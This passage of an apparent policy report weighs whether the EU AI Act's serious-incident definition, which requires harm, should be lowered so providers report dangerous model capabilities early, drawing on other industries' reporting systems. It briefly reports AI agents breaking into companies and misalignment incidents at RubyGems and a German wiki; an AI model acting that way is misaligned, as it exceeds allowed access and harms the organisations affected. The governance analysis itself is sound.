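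| 4. Grok's images of real people | Users' requests and the resulting images | Direct | Infringement of fundamental-rights obligations; possibly serious harm to health | Yes, if Article 55 applied to the model | Moderate |
| 5. Attack on a hospital | Criminal use of the model | Indirect, through the gang's actions | Death of a person | Yes, within 10 days | High |
| 6a. Published finding, before misuse | Researcher's test | None | None | No | High |
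| 6b. The same finding, after attackers use the model | The attack, not the original test | Indirect, through the attackers' actions | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, within 2 days | High |
| 6c. The same finding, if attackers only copy code from the paper | The original test, if it counts as an incident | Indirect, through publication and the attack | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably | Low |

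## Could the threshold be lowered, and should it be?

Only the European Parliament and the Council can change the definition in Article 3(49). But the Commission could already obtain many harmless findings by asking for them, and signatories of the Code could promise to send them. There is a good case for also requiring every provider to send the AI Office a brief notice when it learns that a model is materially more dangerous than it had thought. Creating a separate duty would work better than widening the definition of "serious incident".

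### Ways to change what providers report

| Means | Who decides | Whom it would bind | What it could do about harmless findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines or a new form | The Commission | No provider | Invite reports and give them a format |
| Information requests | The Commission | Any provider that receives one | Require answers to the questions asked |
| A revised Code | The signatories, with the AI Office's help | Companies that sign it | Require an early notice |
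| Voluntary reports | Each company | Nobody | Inform the AI Office when a company chooses to |
| An amendment to the Act | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Every provider with systemic risk | Require an early notice |

The Commission has so far explained Article 55(1)(c) mainly in its FAQ. It could issue full guidelines on the Act's practical implementation under Article 96, but guidelines can only explain a duty, not enlarge it. Under the EU Treaties, only the legislators can change the essential elements of a law, and the Commission can change other elements only if the law gives it that power. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold of 10^25 operations through a delegated act, a binding measure that Parliament or the Council can block, but gives it no such power over Article 3(49).

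Guidelines could still make it easier to report harmless findings. The Commission could name a contact point, describe what it wants to hear about, and promise to count an early warning in a company's favour when setting a fine. It could also add a box for precautionary reports to its November 2025 form and make the fields on harm optional. Digital Policy Alert notes that companies can use the form to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), so the Commission would have to make clear that a precautionary report goes beyond that duty.

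Bolder guidelines could rely on point (b) of Article 55(1), which requires providers to mitigate systemic risks at Union level. Sometimes a provider cannot do that alone. Suppose a model with publicly downloadable weights turns out to be good at attacking a common type of industrial controller. The provider cannot add safeguards to copies that people already have, so the most useful thing it can do is get a warning to the companies that use the controllers. The Commission could argue that point (b) then requires the provider to alert the authorities. This argument does not depend on the definition of a serious incident, but no court has tested it, and a provider would reply that the legislators put reporting in point (c), not point (b).

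Information requests are a safer route. The AI Office sent its first in August 2026 (Mätzler). The Office could later ask every provider of a model with systemic risk which dangerous capabilities it had found since its last risk assessment. Companies that have not signed the Code would have to answer too, and the Commission can fine a provider for a misleading answer. But if the Office asked once a quarter, a company that found a dangerous capability just after one deadline could keep it to itself for three months.

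Under Article 56(8), the AI Office encourages and facilitates reviews of the Code where appropriate, particularly as new standards emerge. The paragraph sets no date for a review, and it does not let the Office rewrite the Code over the signatories' objections. But signatories can promise more than the Act requires, as they already do for serious cybersecurity breaches. The drafters would have to avoid the term "serious incident", because it requires harm. They could amend Measure 7.6 to require a short notice within, say, five business days of a finding that calls for a new Model Report. A company that disliked the change could refuse to sign the revised Code.

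The European Commission can also clarify the Code without reopening it. Its October 2026 report on Commitment 8 includes priorities for companies and a detailed checklist. A similar report on Measure 7.6 could recommend how soon a company should tell the AI Office about a dangerous finding.

Some companies have already agreed to share such findings with one another. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm to society. The parties include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, although Meta has not signed the Code. The Institute says the details of how companies use the agreement are unclear, and telling a competitor does not inform the AI Office.

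An amendment would bind everyone. Article 112, as enacted in 2024, requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office's powers by 2 August 2028 and the whole Act by 2 August 2029, and to propose changes where appropriate. The Commission can also propose changes earlier, as it did with the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. A new duty would probably take longer, because the Omnibus mainly gave companies more time, and the approaching August deadline for high-risk systems put pressure on the negotiators.

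Legislators dropped the words "might lead" from the 2021 proposal. Restoring them would be a clumsy solution, because the change would also affect providers of high-risk systems and might still miss capabilities that a provider had only inferred. A better solution would be to add to Article 55 a duty modelled on Article 20(2), which requires providers of high-risk systems to inform the authorities of certain risks before anyone is hurt.

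### Why a report after the harm may come too late

If a provider learns in January that its model can plan attacks on electrical substations, and somebody carries one out in May, a report in May can help protect only the other substations. A notice in January would have given the AI Office four months to act.

Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies report only massive damage or loss of life, the authorities learn little that is not already public knowledge. They are writing mainly about American state laws, under which one category of reportable incident requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The argument is weaker in the EU, where one death is enough to make an incident reportable and the public may not know that a model was involved. It is stronger for the largest risks, such as an epidemic, which the authorities would notice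 without an incident report, although they might need one to learn that a model had helped cause it.

Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on how likely information is to change the authorities' or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest including information that is unexpected, indicates advanced abilities in fields such as biology and cyberattacks, or reveals failures of safety or security. This would cover many capability discoveries, including an unexpected finding that a model helps beginners write protocols for growing a virus. It is less clear that it would cover the factoring of RSA-896, because Claude did not find a new method.

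They accept that such a wide trigger suits only light reports, and would use narrower triggers for more demanding disclosures. They also want an agency to be able to adjust the list, because findings that are surprising this year may be routine next year. EU legislators could do this by letting the Commission specify the reportable findings in a delegated act.

An early notice is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the Act allows the Commission and member states to share information with non-EU countries under confidentiality agreements. That matters because most of the companies concerned are American, and the AI Office may not be best placed to assess every finding.

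### What nine other industries do

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim looked for lessons in nine American industries with well-established incident reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They selected reporting systems within these industries and compared them on seven features, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and how close to harm an event must come to be reportable.

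Wei and Heim distinguish four stages for the last of these. A hazard is a dangerous condition in the system itself, and it becomes a situation once the system is exposed to the outside world. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm, and a harm event is one that did. A dangerous ability in a model on the market is best described as a situation, one stage before a near miss. Some reporting systems in nuclear power and civil aerospace appear to accept reports at this stage, but most of the evidence they discuss concerns near misses.

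That evidence favours collecting near misses, because most safety incidents hurt nobody. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. An authority that receives only reports of harm therefore misses most of what it could learn. However, near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary, and researchers agree that authorities should not punish people for reporting their own near misses.

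Mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, as Article 55 does, and it can be effective. By one estimate, compulsory reports from device manufacturers make up 90 percent of the reports in MedWatch, a US Food and Drug Administration database. One study found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 percent on average. But some of these laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key.

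Voluntary reporting has a mixed record. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator and removes reporters' identities, and the regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers might be equally reluctant, since they compete with one another and already share little technical information.

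The AI Office can fine the companies that report to it, so they would probably share few embarrassing findings with it if reporting were purely voluntary. A body without that power might receive more. For example, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could receive reports about models' hacking abilities and pass on the general lessons without naming the company.

An earlier paper, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), also draws on other reporting systems and recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting.

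These comparisons are more useful for deciding how to design a reporting system than whether to have one. Wei and Heim did not weigh costs against benefits, their examples are American, and they focused on safety and rights more than on security. Because they selected industries where reporting is well established, they were also unlikely to find many where it had not proved worthwhile.

### Objections to a lower threshold

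The AI Office could receive more reports than it can assess. If ten providers each reported one finding a week, it would receive 520 reports a year, or about 14 for each of the 38 people in its safety team. That is manageable if each report is a page long and most need no reply, but not if each requires a new evaluation. Legislators could reduce the number by requiring reports only for findings that materially undermine a provider's risk assessment. They could also let companies combine lesser findings in a periodic report, which Arnold and Llerena recommend for many kinds of incident.

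A lower threshold would also lead to disputes about which findings are dangerous enough to report. Wei and Heim describe a similar problem in the US, where the road-safety regulator was unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that there were defects, or that the defects concerned safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same faults the regulator had identified. AI companies could be just as evasive about a word like "material".

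One solution would be to require a notice whenever a finding moves a model into a higher risk tier. However, companies define these tiers themselves and could set them so high that they seldom had to report anything. The AI Office would therefore need its own minimum list of findings that must be reported. The list might include a finding that a model gives beginners substantial help with a biological weapon, or that it can complete a simulated attack on industrial controls without expert help. There would still be borderline cases, but they also arise under the harm requirement, as OpenAI's report on the German wiki shows.

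A duty to report findings also gives companies a reason not to look for them. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum testing requirements, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by skipping a risk assessment. The EU already has some such requirements: Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, and the Code adds detail for signatories. Independent researchers also test models, so a company that avoids looking may first learn of a finding about its model from their published work.

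This answer is only partly convincing, because a company can meet every formal requirement and still test half-heartedly. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal choices such as when to stop testing. Companies may also write less down. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms do so intentionally if they fear that their incident reports will be used against them in court.

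The legislators could reduce this problem by promising not to fine companies for findings they report, while keeping fines for companies that conceal them. The protection should not cover what a company does after reporting. A provider that reported a dangerous ability and then left the model unchanged for six months should still be liable for the delay.

Reports could also leak. A full account of how a model helped someone grow a virus would be useful to people who want to cause harm, and an office that collected such accounts would attract hackers. Article 78 already obliges the Commission to keep such information confidential, but that does not prevent hacking. The first notice, however, need only identify the model, describe the ability in general terms, and explain how confident the provider is and what it has done so far. The AI Office could inspect the prompts and protocols later,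 on the provider's premises if necessary.

Finally, a notice need not duplicate the Model Report update that signatories must already make after a sufficiently serious finding. It could be an early summary of that update, which could take several weeks to complete, and the company could withdraw it if further tests showed that the finding was wrong. Signatories could fairly object to reporting the same thing twice if the notice had to contain a full risk assessment. Companies that have not signed the Code have not promised an update at all.

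The disincentive to test is the most worrying of these problems, because it could leave both the company and the AI Office knowing less than they do now. It is a good reason to keep the duty narrow and to protect companies that report promptly, but a weaker reason to have no duty. Companies already have an incentive to avoid awkward findings, because under the Code these can force them to redo a risk assessment or restrict a profitable model.

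### Who asked for a change in 2026?

The most direct proposal for the EU came from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends that both American states and the EU extend mandatory reporting to near misses. It also recommends covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and piloting safe harbours (legal protection for companies that report early and candidly).

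Kara points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had broken into, and AI firms' own disclosures. This is good evidence that the reporting rules do not keep the public informed, but weaker evidence that they failed to inform the AI Office, since companies can report to it confidentially. Even if the EU adopted the proposal, a capability discovery would become reportable only if legislators defined "near miss" more broadly than the Code does.

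Other groups focused on enforcement. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the EU to enforce its existing rules fully and to build the capacity to check providers' claims about their models, such as evaluation results. Members of the European Parliament Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined them, as did researchers including Stuart Russell. The demands Uuk describes do not include lowering the threshold for serious incidents.

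Better verification could reveal some harmless findings without a new reporting duty. Martino Lena mentions a proposal from Hungary that could do the same by placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. A team working alongside a company's own testers might hear of a dangerous ability on the day they found it. But such teams would be much harder to arrange than a one-page notice, especially at companies based outside the Union.

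Much of the debate in Parliament was about liability. For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, about the gaps left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members were split over reviving such rules. Liability can encourage companies to be careful, but it would not give the authorities an early warning, because victims can normally claim only after suffering damage.

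In September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment incidents faster, according to Euractiv. The framework could help with events like those at RubyGems and the German wiki, but a dangerous ability that a model shows only when a tester asks for it is not misalignment. Neither the large providers nor the Commission appears to have taken a public position on whether Article 3(49) should continue to require harm.
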